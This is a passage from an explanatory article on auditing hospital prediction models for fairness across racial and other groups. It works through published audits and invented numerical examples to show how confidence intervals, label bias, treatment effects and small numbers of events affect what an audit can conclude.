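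Choosing the fairness measure in advance matters because the model that looks fairest can depend on the measure. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared several models in Maryland and Florida. In Florida, a modified HOSPITAL score had the smallest racial gap in false positive rates, and the LACE score had the smallest gap in false negative rates. In both states, the models missed more readmissions among White patients and raised more false alarms among Black patients. Whether that pattern disadvantages Black patients depends on whether a flag leads to a benefit, such as extra help after discharge, or to something unhelpful, such as an unnecessarily long stay.

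### Equal AUROC, unequal sensitivity

Many published comparisons between racial groups use AUROC. When calculated separately for each group, AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients against others in the same group, but an alert threshold applies to everyone. The invented example below has eight patients in each group, and every predicted risk in group B is half the corresponding risk in group A.

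| | Risks of patients with the event | Risks of patients without the event | AUROC | Sensitivity at 40% | False positive rate at 40% | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% | 50%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 15/16 = 0.94 | 4/4 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Group B | 45%, 40%, 35%, 20% | 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% | 15/16 = 0.94 | 2/4 = 50% | 0/4 = 0% | 4/2 = 2.0 |

In each group, the model correctly ranks 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without. But at a shared threshold of 40%, it flags all four patients with events in group A and only two in group B. This is because the model underestimates risk in group B, which had twice as many events as predicted (an observed-to-expected ratio of 2). Lowering the threshold to 20% for group B alone would make the two groups' results identical, but the hospital would then be using race to decide whom to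 flag.

### Uncertainty and the number of comparisons

Each group's result needs a confidence interval, which auditors commonly calculate with the bootstrap. The auditor randomly draws a sample as large as the group from the group's patients, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

The bootstrap works badly when a group has very few events. Lu and colleagues got some intervals that extended below 0% or above 100% and others with no width. They recommend using exact methods for small groups and reporting fractions, since "2 of 22" is much more informative than "9%". Their supplement lists an AUROC of 0 for one group, but that group had only three patients, so the value means almost nothing.

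An audit of many groups on several measures will also find some gaps by chance. Even with no real disparities, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would have to meet a level of 0.25%. This makes a real gap in a small group even harder to detect. The auditor can reduce this loss of statistical power by naming one main measure and a few main comparisons beforehand and treating everything else as exploratory.

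### The four-fifths test

Some audits replace or supplement significance tests with a fixed limit. The best-known is the four-fifths test, which comes from American employment law. Ahmed explains that the test divides one group's rate of favourable predictions by another's and flags the model if the ratio falls outside roughly 0.80 to 1.25.

Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, applied the test to four models that predict readmission within 30 days of surgery. Of the 112,077 patients in their data, 67.2% were White, 9.2% were Black, 5.6% were "other" and 18% had no recorded race. The models passed when Black patients were compared with White patients and failed only for the "other" category.

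A hospital would have difficulty knowing what to do with that result. "Other" combines people who may have little in common, and Ahmed points out that it may include patients whose race was recorded wrongly or not self-reported. The test also does not account for outcomes, so an accurate model could fail because patients in this category returned to hospital less often. Passing does not show that a model makes similar errors in each group either, since Lucas and colleagues found significant differences between racial groups in AUROC and in both error rates for every model.

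The result can depend on which prediction counts as favourable. Suppose a model flags 6% of one group and 10% of another. If being flagged counts as favourable because it brings extra care, the ratio is 0.6 and the model fails. If not being flagged counts as favourable, the rates are 94% and 90%, the ratio is 1.04, and the same model passes.

Hourmozdi and colleagues applied the same limits to false negative rates, which do take outcomes into account, and their models passed for Black patients. But only 59 of the patients with amyloidosis were Black. The best model missed 15% of all cases, and at that rate it would have missed about 9 of the 59. If it missed 15% of White cases, 12 missed Black cases would have been enough to fail. The paper's conclusion that the risk of harm from racial bias was low therefore depends on about three patients. Fewer than ten of the patients with amyloidosis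 were Hispanic, and Hourmozdi and colleagues withheld the exact number.

### The Stanford audit

The Stanford audit is unusually well documented. It covered two models that help staff decide which patients to approach about advance care planning, a conversation about the care patients would want if they became seriously ill. The models were Epic's End-of-Life Index, which has 46 inputs, and Stanford's own model, which has 13,189, and neither used race.

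Lu and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, and counted each "no" as an event. Waiting for deaths would have delayed the audit by a year or more. With chocolates as an incentive, 70 of 79 primary care clinicians and 18 of 22 hospital doctors replied. Two oncologists answered for all their own inpatients. The audit therefore measured how well the models agreed with clinicians, who may be wrong. In earlier studies, clinicians' answers to this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die.

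The clearest disparity was in inpatient oncology, where the researchers tested Epic's index at its 45% threshold.

| Group | Events | Flagged | Sensitivity | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 105 | 28 | 27% | 3.0 |
| Hispanic patients with race "Other" | 22 | 2 | 9% | 6.9 |
| Men in that group | 13 | 0 | 0% | 9.0 |

The model missed all 13 events among the men in the group and flagged two of the group's other nine, so the problem would have been less obvious without the breakdown by sex. The model flagged 26 of 83 events (31%) among everyone outside the group, so the disparity measured against them is 22 percentage points rather than 18. The supplement by Lu and colleagues shows that these patients did not stand out by AUROC.

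The 0 out of 13 result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers counted admissions, and some patients had more than one, so the 13 events may come from fewer than 13 men. The bootstrap can't be used to estimate the uncertainty, because resampling 13 misses gives 0% every time. An exact 95% interval would reach about 25%, just below the overall figure of 27%, which is itself uncertain. The researchers calculated a minimum sample size beforehand, but they based it on calibration in the whole cohort. For oncology it came to 19 patients, far too few to compare racial groups.

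It is also unclear whether the model underestimated these patients' risk or the oncologists overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the oncologists expected death about equally often across racial groups. That pattern did not hold on the general wards, where clinicians expected death for only 18% of Hispanic patients with race "Other", compared with 44% of patients overall.

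The audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of the three settings, over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analysing data took 48 hours, and clinicians took about nine to give and record their answers. The researchers estimate that they could repeat the work in 75 hours. A hospital that already has reliable outcome data could presumably do it even faster. Eight of ten staff who saw the results and answered a survey named poor demographic data as a barrier to doing such audits routinely.

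### The Pennsylvania audit

Teeple, Chivers and colleagues had far more data in *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*. They tested a model that predicts death within six months, which the University of Pennsylvania's health system developed to prompt palliative care consultations. The audit covered 58,464 adult admissions of 41,327 patients to three hospitals in 2017, excluding a few types such as obstetric and hospice care.

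| Measure | Black patients minus non-Hispanic White patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.1 points | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| False positive rate | −6.0 points | −6.7 to −5.2 |
| False negative rate | +4.9 points | 2.3 to 7.8 |

The model was more accurate for Black patients but missed more of their deaths. This can happen because accuracy counts all correct predictions together, and most patients survive. Flagging fewer people in one group produces fewer false alarms among survivors, which can outweigh the extra missed deaths. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model favoured Black patients, although it was less likely to identify those who might have benefited from palliative care. Neither AUROC nor an overall measure of calibration showed a consistent difference between the groups.

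The interval for the false negative rate, which depends only on patients who died, is more than three times as wide as the one for the false positive rate. The size of the gap in false negative rates remained fairly uncertain even with tens of thousands of admissions.

Teeple and colleagues suggest age as a possible cause. Age had the second-largest effect in the model, and Black patients were younger on average, so they would tend to get lower scores. The model also missed more deaths among Hispanic patients, younger patients, people with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and residents of poorer areas.

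### CHARTwatch and neighbourhood measures

Some hospitals cannot follow this procedure because their race data are missing or too poor to use. Colacci, Pou-Prom, Siddiqi and colleagues faced this problem in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (2025). They studied CHARTwatch, which warns staff on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital when a patient is at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Instead of each patient's race, they used the share of racialised people and newcomers in the patient's neighbourhood.

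This measure has the same name as part of ON-Marg, an index of marginalisation in Ontario. *Impact of Marginalization Dimensions on Survival Disparities in Epithelial Ovarian Cancer* describes how ON-Marg uses census data for small areas, including the percentage of residents who immigrated within the past five years. Everyone in an area gets the same value, whatever their own background.

CHARTwatch's sensitivity was broadly similar across neighbourhoods and across groups based on age, sex and homelessness. Its false positive rate was higher among the oldest patients. The researchers did not examine combinations of characteristics because there were too few events.

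Similar results across neighbourhoods are only weak evidence that the model works equally well across racial groups. Suppose the model's sensitivity were 60% for racialised patients and 80% for everyone else. If racialised patients made up 60% of those with events in one set of neighbourhoods and 20% in another, sensitivity would be 68% in the first and 76% in the second. The difference between neighbourhoods would be only 8 points, although the difference between racial groups was 20, and the auditor would need many more events to detect it.

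The researchers also examined what staff did after an alert, comparing the period after the launch in late 2020 with an earlier one. The share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, but the share among other patients did not change significantly. The researchers could not have found that difference in care from stored predictions and outcomes alone.

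## When does a measured gap, or its absence, mislead?

A precisely measured disparity can still be misleading, because adding patients to an audit reduces sampling error but does not correct for differences in underlying risk between groups, or for events or patients missing from the records. Any of these can produce a gap when the model predicts equally well for every group, or hide a real one.

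### Groups with different mixes of risk

A model can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still have different sensitivity in each. In the invented example below, the model gives each patient a predicted risk of 5%, 20% or 60%, and in both groups exactly that percentage of the patients at each level have the event. The hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more.

| Predicted risk | Group A: patients | Group A: events | Group B: patients | Group B: events |
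|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (not flagged) | 800 | 40 | 960 | 48 |
| 20% (flagged) | 200 | 40 | 180 | 36 |
| 60% (flagged) | 200 | 120 | 60 | 36 |
| Total | 1,200 | 200 | 1,200 | 120 |

The model flags 160 of the 200 events in group A (80%) but only 72 of the 120 in group B (60%). Its positive predictive value is 40% in group A and 30% in group B, and its AUROC is 0.82 and 0.74, counting ties as half. These gaps arise because group B has fewer high-risk patients, so a larger share of its events occurs among the many low-risk patients, whom the model correctly leaves below the threshold.

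The hospital could raise sensitivity in group B to 80% by flagging half of the 960 patients with a 5% risk. That would catch 24 more events and cause 456 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra event caught. A 10% threshold implies that the hospital accepts at most nine false alarms per event.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied several ways in which groups can differ. Even the best possible model did not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of these cases. Because the analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model, collecting data from more patients would not change this result.

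For some diagnostic models, the disease may be more common in one group but produce the same pattern of symptoms and test results in both. A model without race will then have the same sensitivity in both groups at any threshold, but its calibration will differ, because it will underestimate risk in the group where the disease is more common. So whether an auditor should expect equal sensitivity depends partly on how the inputs and the outcome are related.

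Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The auditor chooses a variable that might explain the gap, such as predicted risk, and weights all patients so that the variable has the same distribution as in the group. In the example, weighting all 2,400 patients to match group B's mix of risks gives a sensitivity of 60%, the same as group B's, so the difference in the mix of risks accounts for the whole gap.

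The researchers also tried this on American census data, with models that predicted income and enrolment in public health insurance. Weighting on the models' inputs explained much more of the racial differences in performance for income than for insurance. Adding race to the insurance model also improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that enrolment differed by race among people with the same inputs.

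A gap can still be harmful even when differences in predicted risk explain it. The mix of predicted risks depends on how informative the model's inputs are for each group, as well as on how ill its members are. Suppose a further blood test could split group B's 960 low-risk patients into 60 with a 60% risk and 900 with a risk of about 1.3%. Flagging those 60 would raise sensitivity from 60% to 90%, even though the original model was perfectly calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that their method can fail to distinguish a poorly fitted model from an unavoidable difference. An auditor who finds that risk explains the gap should still ask whether the model could identify more of the missed patients with better inputs.

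### Events missing from the records

Label bias can hide a real gap in sensitivity. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 events, and the model flags 80 of the events in group A and 60 in group B. Staff record every event in group A but never diagnose 25 of the 40 events that the model missed in group B. Measured sensitivity is then 80% in both groups (80/100 and 60/75), although true sensitivity in group B is 60%.

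| | True events | Flagged | Recorded events | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 100 | 60 | 75 | 60% | 80% |

The audit wrongly counts the 25 undiagnosed patients as true negatives, so it measures a 20-point disparity as zero. Adding a million patients whose diagnoses were recorded the same way would make the auditor more confident in this wrong result.

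The effect depends on which events go unrecorded. If the 25 unrecorded events were a random quarter of group B's events, the model would have flagged 15 of them, and measured sensitivity would be 45 out of 75, the correct 60%. But those 15 would count as false alarms, so the model would appear to overestimate risk in group B. The first pattern, in which the model missed the unrecorded events, seems more likely when the model and the doctors rely on the same warning signs, because patients the model rates as low risk won't worry the doctors either.

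Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe how unequal laboratory testing can hide a model's underestimation of one group's risk. Many sepsis models, for example, use an outcome defined partly by test results, so an untested patient counts as negative. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of its cases go unrecorded. A model trained on those records can learn to underestimate the group's risk, which may lead to even less testing. The low predictions would appear accurate in an audit that used the same records.

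Testing rates differ by race, though not always in the same direction. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor. They matched visits exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. In Boston, White patients were more likely than Black patients to have a blood culture, which looks for infection in the blood (10.3% versus 9.5%), but less likely to have a troponin test, which looks for heart damage (17.2% versus 19.3%). The results in Ann Arbor were similar.

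These differences are much smaller than the one in the invented example. Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures. If group B had 8% fewer recorded infections as a result, and the model had missed all the unrecorded ones, the group's measured sensitivity would be 60 out of 92, or 65%, which would hide a quarter of the 20-point gap. But the matching may not have captured every difference in how ill patients were, and nobody knows how many infections a full set of tests would have found. The researchers note that without true diagnoses, no one can measure how much the testing differences distort a model's performance.

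An auditor can at least compare testing rates between racial groups among patients with similar predicted risks. Automatically identifying the cause of a disparity is harder. Roy and colleagues' audit tool tries to distinguish disparities caused by the model from those caused by errors in the outcome data, and it did so perfectly on synthetic data that they designed. But the tool depends on the auditor naming the right proxies in advance. When it missed a bias that the researchers had planted, it reported no material disparity, and in 12 runs it wrongly attributed a disparity caused by the model to the outcome data.

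An outcome can also be recorded correctly and still be the wrong measure of what patients need, as the earlier example of medical costs showed.

### Tested patients and prevented events

Dropping untested patients from the audit, rather than counting them as negative, leaves measured sensitivity unchanged because untested patients have no recorded events either way. But it changes the false positive rate and PPV, which then describe only the kind of patient doctors choose to test.

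Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for selective testing by weighting the tested patients. If doctors tested one in four patients with a certain set of symptoms, each tested patient with those symptoms counts as four. A second weight adjusts for differences between the hospital that supplied the data and the one that plans to use the model. In experiments on intensive care records, using both weights gave an estimate closer to the model's true error than correcting for only one problem.

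The method requires that doctors' decisions to test depended only on recorded information, apart from chance. If a doctor ordered a test because a patient looked grey but did not record it, the weights will be wrong. The data cannot show whether this happened. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of being tested, since weighting cannot make up for kinds that nobody tested. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, also calculates the range of performance consistent with the data when the first assumption is too strong.

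Measured performance can also mislead once staff act on a model's alerts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to an alert with fluids and steroids and the patient's blood pressure holds, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, so more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

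This can reverse a comparison between racial groups. Suppose each group would have 100 events without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them in each. Staff respond quickly in group A and prevent 40 of the flagged events, but respond slowly in group B and prevent only 10.

- In group A, 60 events remain, of which the model flagged 40, so measured sensitivity is 67%.
- In group B, 90 events remain, of which the model flagged 70, so measured sensitivity is 78%.

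The model warned staff equally well about both groups, but in the audit it appears to work worse for the group that received better care.

Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and doctors do not offer anyone below 10% a machine to oxygenate their blood. The patients die, and a later version of the model, trained on those deaths, gives similar patients a 0% chance. An audit would find these predictions accurate. If the patients denied this treatment were mostly from one racial group, the model would look especially accurate for that group.

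Leaving out everyone who received the treatment does not solve this problem. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that hospitals often treat everyone above a threshold, so the untreated patients all have low scores. Weighting can't help, because no untreated patients have high scores to count more heavily. A randomised trial's control group includes such patients and gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model predicts outcomes without the treatment. But using only the control group discards the events in the treated group. Chen and colleagues therefore reweight treated patients to resemble those who would have had the event without treatment. In their tests, they identified the better of two models more reliably this way than by using the control group alone.

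Few hospitals will run a trial for an audit. The simplest alternative is to use predictions the model made before staff could see them, if the hospital stored any. Ordinary care may have prevented some events in those patients, but the model did not influence that care.

### Patients outside the cohort

An audit covers only people who reached the hospital and, usually, only those whom the hospital admitted. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Fair?* that unequal access to care can limit how much data health records hold about some groups, including Black patients. Admission rates also differed in the emergency department study above, where the Boston hospital admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients in the matched group.

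Suppose a hospital sends home more patients from one group in the early stages of sepsis. Some get worse at home, and some die there or go to another hospital. An audit of inpatients counts none of these events. The patients from that group who are admitted are the more obviously ill, and the model probably flags them easily, so its sensitivity for the group looks high.

Pfohl and colleagues (2025) show that a model that predicts as well as possible for each group will remain calibrated in the full population if entry into the data depends only on a patient's group or on the model's inputs. Calibration is not guaranteed if entry also depends on the outcome. Weighting is of limited use here because it requires at least the inputs of the people the auditor wants to represent, and the hospital has no record of people who never came.

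How much it matters that some patients are missing from the cohort depends on the model's purpose. Inpatients are the right cohort for auditing a ward alert, although the audit doesn't measure whether patients are admitted fairly. For a model that selects people for screening or outreach, the missing patients may be the ones who would benefit most.

### Equal errors, calibration or net benefit

Even with complete records, people disagree about what an audit should compare. Some think error rates should be equal across groups. Gao and colleagues report that health researchers use error-rate measures widely, especially when a missed case does the most harm. This view is appealing because a patient who is about to deteriorate should have the same chance of an alert whatever their race. The case for equal error rates seems strongest for what *Predictably unequal* calls polar decisions, where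 nearly everyone would prefer the same result, such as a place on a scarce programme.

A second view is that the model should be calibrated within each group. A single threshold then treats patients with the same predicted risk alike, and the hospital accepts the same number of false alarms per event for patients at the threshold in every group. However, a calibrated model may not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Group B's average risk in the first example was 10%, so a model that gave every patient in the group a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for identifying which of its patients were at higher risk.

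Supporters of a third view judge a model by its net benefit, which weighs events caught against false alarms. With r as the outcome rate and t as the threshold, the earlier formula becomes:

net benefit = sensitivity × r − false positive rate × (1 − r) × t / (1 − t)

In the first example, group B's net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.156 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.044, equivalent to catching 44 events per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging enough low-risk patients to match group A's sensitivity would halve group B's net benefit to 0.022. Given how the hospital weighs missed events against false alarms, equal sensitivity would leave group B worse off.

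Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, found a similar pattern in real data. They used American insurance claims to build models of the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and fatal heart disease in people aged 40 to 75. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, and the researchers tested risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They compared training one model on everyone in the ordinary way with training separate models for each group, and with methods that penalise differences between groups or focus on the worst-served group.

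With ordinary training, sensitivity and false positive rates were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common the disease was in each group. Penalising these differences made the error rates more equal, but AUROC fell in every group as the penalty increased. Light penalties did little harm and sometimes improved calibration, while heavy ones clearly reduced net benefit for every group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again. No method consistently gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

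These experiments are good evidence against forcing error rates to be equal when, as the researchers assumed, the outcome data are sound and the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the recorded outcome could hide serious unfairness, and recommend looking for an outcome less prone to error. Their results also concern how to train a model, so they are not a reason for an auditor to ignore a gap in sensitivity.

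Net benefit has its own problem when an auditor compares groups. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm where the disease is more common. They propose a subgroup version:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − r + λ × net benefit

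Here λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). A group with no disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone has the disease and nobody is treated scores 0.

The researchers applied this to diabetes prevention in 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. With no treatment, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their score was 32 points lower, a loss of more than half their gain. Treating a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it did so by making both groups worse off. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a policy is fairer.

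For a hospital auditing an existing model, net benefit is most useful for comparing possible remedies within the same group.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* and try to value what happens to patients after the prediction. They studied UTICalc, which helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to get a urine sample from a feverish child under two. The first version used race, which the third replaced with the child's history of urinary infections and the length of the fever. Both versions recommend a catheter when the predicted risk of infection is 2% or more.

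The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points with the newer version. In the researchers' model of the decisions that follow, 27 of 112 Black children got a catheter only with the newer version, and 7 only with the older one. But expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, hardly changed overall (0.9504 and 0.9499). The difference between the groups went from 0.015 to 0.007, in favour of Black children both times, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that equalising predictions did not make outcomes fairer.

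That conclusion depends heavily on measuring utility only by estimated bills, such as $900 for a basic emergency visit and $1,300 for one with a catheter. A missed infection costs a second visit and $4 of antibiotics. The pain of the catheter and any kidney damage from a late diagnosis do not count. The calculation also takes its probabilities from the models, so a model that underestimated Black children's risk would make their prospects look better than they were. However, recalibrating the models made little difference to overall utility. The comparison used fewer than 300 children, too few for a non-significant result to show that outcomes were equally fair under both versions.

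## Why do a few events leave an audit inconclusive?

An audit is inconclusive when its data are compatible with both a serious disparity and no disparity. This happens easily when a group has few events, even if it has many patients.

### Precision depends on events, not patients

The standard error of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the true value, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. For a sensitivity s measured on E events, the standard error is:

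SE(sensitivity) = √[ s × (1 − s) / E ]

The formula does not include the number of patients, so twenty events give the same precision among 400 patients as among 40,000. Because of the square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many events.

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) and AUROC use data from every patient, but their precision also depends mainly on events when the outcome is rare. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give a standard error for each. With φ as the share of patients who have the event and A as the AUROC, they are approximately:

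SE(ln O:E) = √[ (1 − φ) / E ]

SE(AUROC) = √{ A(1 − A) × [ (1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A) ] / [ 2E(1 − φ) ] }

The first formula is on the logarithmic scale, so the auditor calculates the interval on that scale and converts its endpoints back. The second is a simplified version of the published formula and is accurate for more than about 100 patients. In both, patients without the event affect the result only through φ. With 20 events and an AUROC of 0.80, increasing the number of patients from 400 to 40,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.051 to 0.049.

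The table shows 95% intervals for a group in which 5% of patients have the event.

| Events | Patients | Sensitivity of 80% | O:E of 1 | AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 44% to 97% | 0.55 to 1.83 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 400 | 56% to 94% | 0.65 to 1.53 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 66% to 90% | 0.76 to 1.31 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 71% to 87% | 0.83 to 1.21 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
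| 200 | 4,000 | 74% to 85% | 0.87 to 1.14 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The sensitivity intervals come from an exact method because the simple formula works poorly with few events. For 8 events flagged out of 10, the simple formula gives an interval of 55% to 105%, although sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The exact interval stays within that limit but is hardly more useful, since the model could still be missing more than half of the group's events or almost none.

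### Comparing two groups

A disparity is less certain than either of the two estimates behind it. If the groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference) = √[ SE(group 1)² + SE(group 2)² ]

In the invented hospital described earlier, the model flagged 160 of 200 events in the large group (80%) and 13 of 20 in the small group (65%). The standard errors of these rates are 2.8 and 10.7 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is 11.0 points. The 95% interval for the 15-point disparity runs from 7 points in the small group's favour to 37 points against it. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small group. Even with unlimited events in the large group, the standard error of the difference would fall only to 10.7 points.

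Most published audits report a P value instead of this interval. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real disparity. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below .05. For the invented hospital, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives P = .15.

To interpret that result, the auditor needs to know the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real disparity of a given size. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 65% in the small group, and the large group's measured sensitivity is 80%. The test is then significant only if the model flags 12 or fewer of the small group's 20 events. That would happen about 40% of the time, so the audit would miss a real 15-point disparity about 60% of the time.

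The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true disparity that the test would detect with a stated power, conventionally 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). If both groups had a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error would be 9.4 points, so the minimum detectable difference would be about 26 points. The model would have to miss nearly half of the small group's events for this audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. Detecting a 15-point disparity with the same power would take about 100 events in the small group, and a 10-point disparity would take several hundred.

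Low power also makes significant results misleading. Flagging 12 of 20 events is a sensitivity of 60%, so a measured disparity in this audit can be statistically significant only if it is at least 20 points. If the true disparity is 15 points, every significant result will overstate it.

### The P-WIN trial

P-WIN is a model used for research at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. It estimates the risk that a patient in paediatric intensive care will soon need resuscitation, a machine to oxygenate the blood, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues built it from admissions between 2014 and 2020 (*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, 2026). The model has 550 inputs: 335 about medications, 110 from laboratory tests, 103 from vital signs and other bedside records, and two demographic inputs, age and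 sex.

The researchers then tested P-WIN on 5,144 patients treated in 2021 and 2022. They compared AUROC across groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex, insurance and age, and the only significant difference was a higher AUROC for newborns than for children aged 2 to 11. They called the absence of other significant differences reassuring, but groups with equal AUROC can still differ in sensitivity.

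These data could have supported a useful comparison of sensitivity. They included 504 events, and 29% of the patients were Black and 47% White. If events were divided in the same proportions, the smallest detectable difference in sensitivity between Black and White patients would have been about 12 percentage points, or somewhat more because some patients had several events.

The first published comparison of sensitivity came from a much smaller dataset. Tweedy and colleagues ran P-WIN for 90 days, from January to April 2026, without showing the alerts to staff, so the alerts could not affect care. An event counted as detected if P-WIN produced an alert 1 to 24 hours before it. P-WIN detected 73% of the 99 events, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing automated tool. Those 99 events were enough to establish the improvement because the difference was large and the researchers compared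 both systems on the same events.

It was much less informative about race. The last column of the table is calculated from the published intervals.

| Group | Patients with events | Sensitivity (95% interval) | P value against White patients | Gap from White patients (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29 | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.93) | | |
| Black | 15 | 0.57 (0.33 to 0.81) | .07 | 26 points (0 to 52) |
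| Other races | 16 | 0.69 (0.50 to 0.85) | .24 | 14 points (−6 to 34) |

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are roughly 5.4 points for White patients and 12.2 for Black patients. Combining them gives a standard error of 13.4 points for the gap. The gap is 26 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 52 points. The results are compatible with equal sensitivity, but also with a model that misses 52 more of every 100 events in Black patients than in White patients.

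Because none of the differences was significant, the paper states that P-WIN "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". It also lists low statistical power as a limitation, says that some groups had too few events for definitive conclusions, and recommends further testing. This limitation undermines the claim of fairness. The best estimate from this trial is that P-WIN missed 43% of events in Black patients and 17% in White patients, and the data are barely compatible with equal sensitivity.

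The trial could have missed even a very large disparity. With a standard error of 13.4 points, the minimum detectable difference, which a trial of this size has an 80% chance of finding, is about 37 points. If P-WIN detects 83% of events in White patients, it would have to detect fewer than half of those in Black patients to produce a difference that large. Reducing the minimum detectable difference to 15 points would take about six times as many events, or a year and a half of data at the same rate.

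The results do not show that P-WIN is unfair, either. The researchers made five comparisons, two for race and one each for sex, ethnicity and insurance. Even if there were no real disparities, five independent tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one P value of .07 or lower.

The 99 events also came from only 62 patients. The researchers made these comparisons with Fisher's exact test, which treats each event as independent even though the model may miss the same patient repeatedly. They reduced this problem by ignoring any event within 24 hours of an earlier one, but the patients still averaged 1.6 events each.

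A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of events per patient and ρ is the correlation between events in the same patient. With m = 1.6 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the variance rises by 30% and the standard error by 14%. If the published intervals also treat events as independent, the interval for the gap between Black and White patients would widen to about −4 to 56 points. Resampling whole patients instead of events would account for the correlation without assuming a value for it, although 15 Black patients is a small sample to draw from.

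Even a very high P value is weak evidence of equality in a trial of this size. Sensitivity was 0.72 for male patients and 0.73 for female patients, with P = 1.0. Based on the published intervals, the true difference could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

The same hospital has another model, F-WIN, which predicts when a child on an ordinary ward will need an emergency transfer to intensive care. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* that it has 647 inputs, only one of them demographic. They tested it on 22,180 ward stays from 2023 and 2024, of which 207 ended in such a transfer. As in the first P-WIN study, they compared groups by AUROC and found no significant racial difference.

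Black children made up 23% of the patients in that test, so they would account for about 47 events if events were proportional to their share of patients. That is enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.91 to within about 0.04. But at the threshold where F-WIN detected 74% of events a day ahead, the group's sensitivity would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. A reader who saw only the AUROC would think the comparison was precise and miss this uncertainty.

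### Groups with no events

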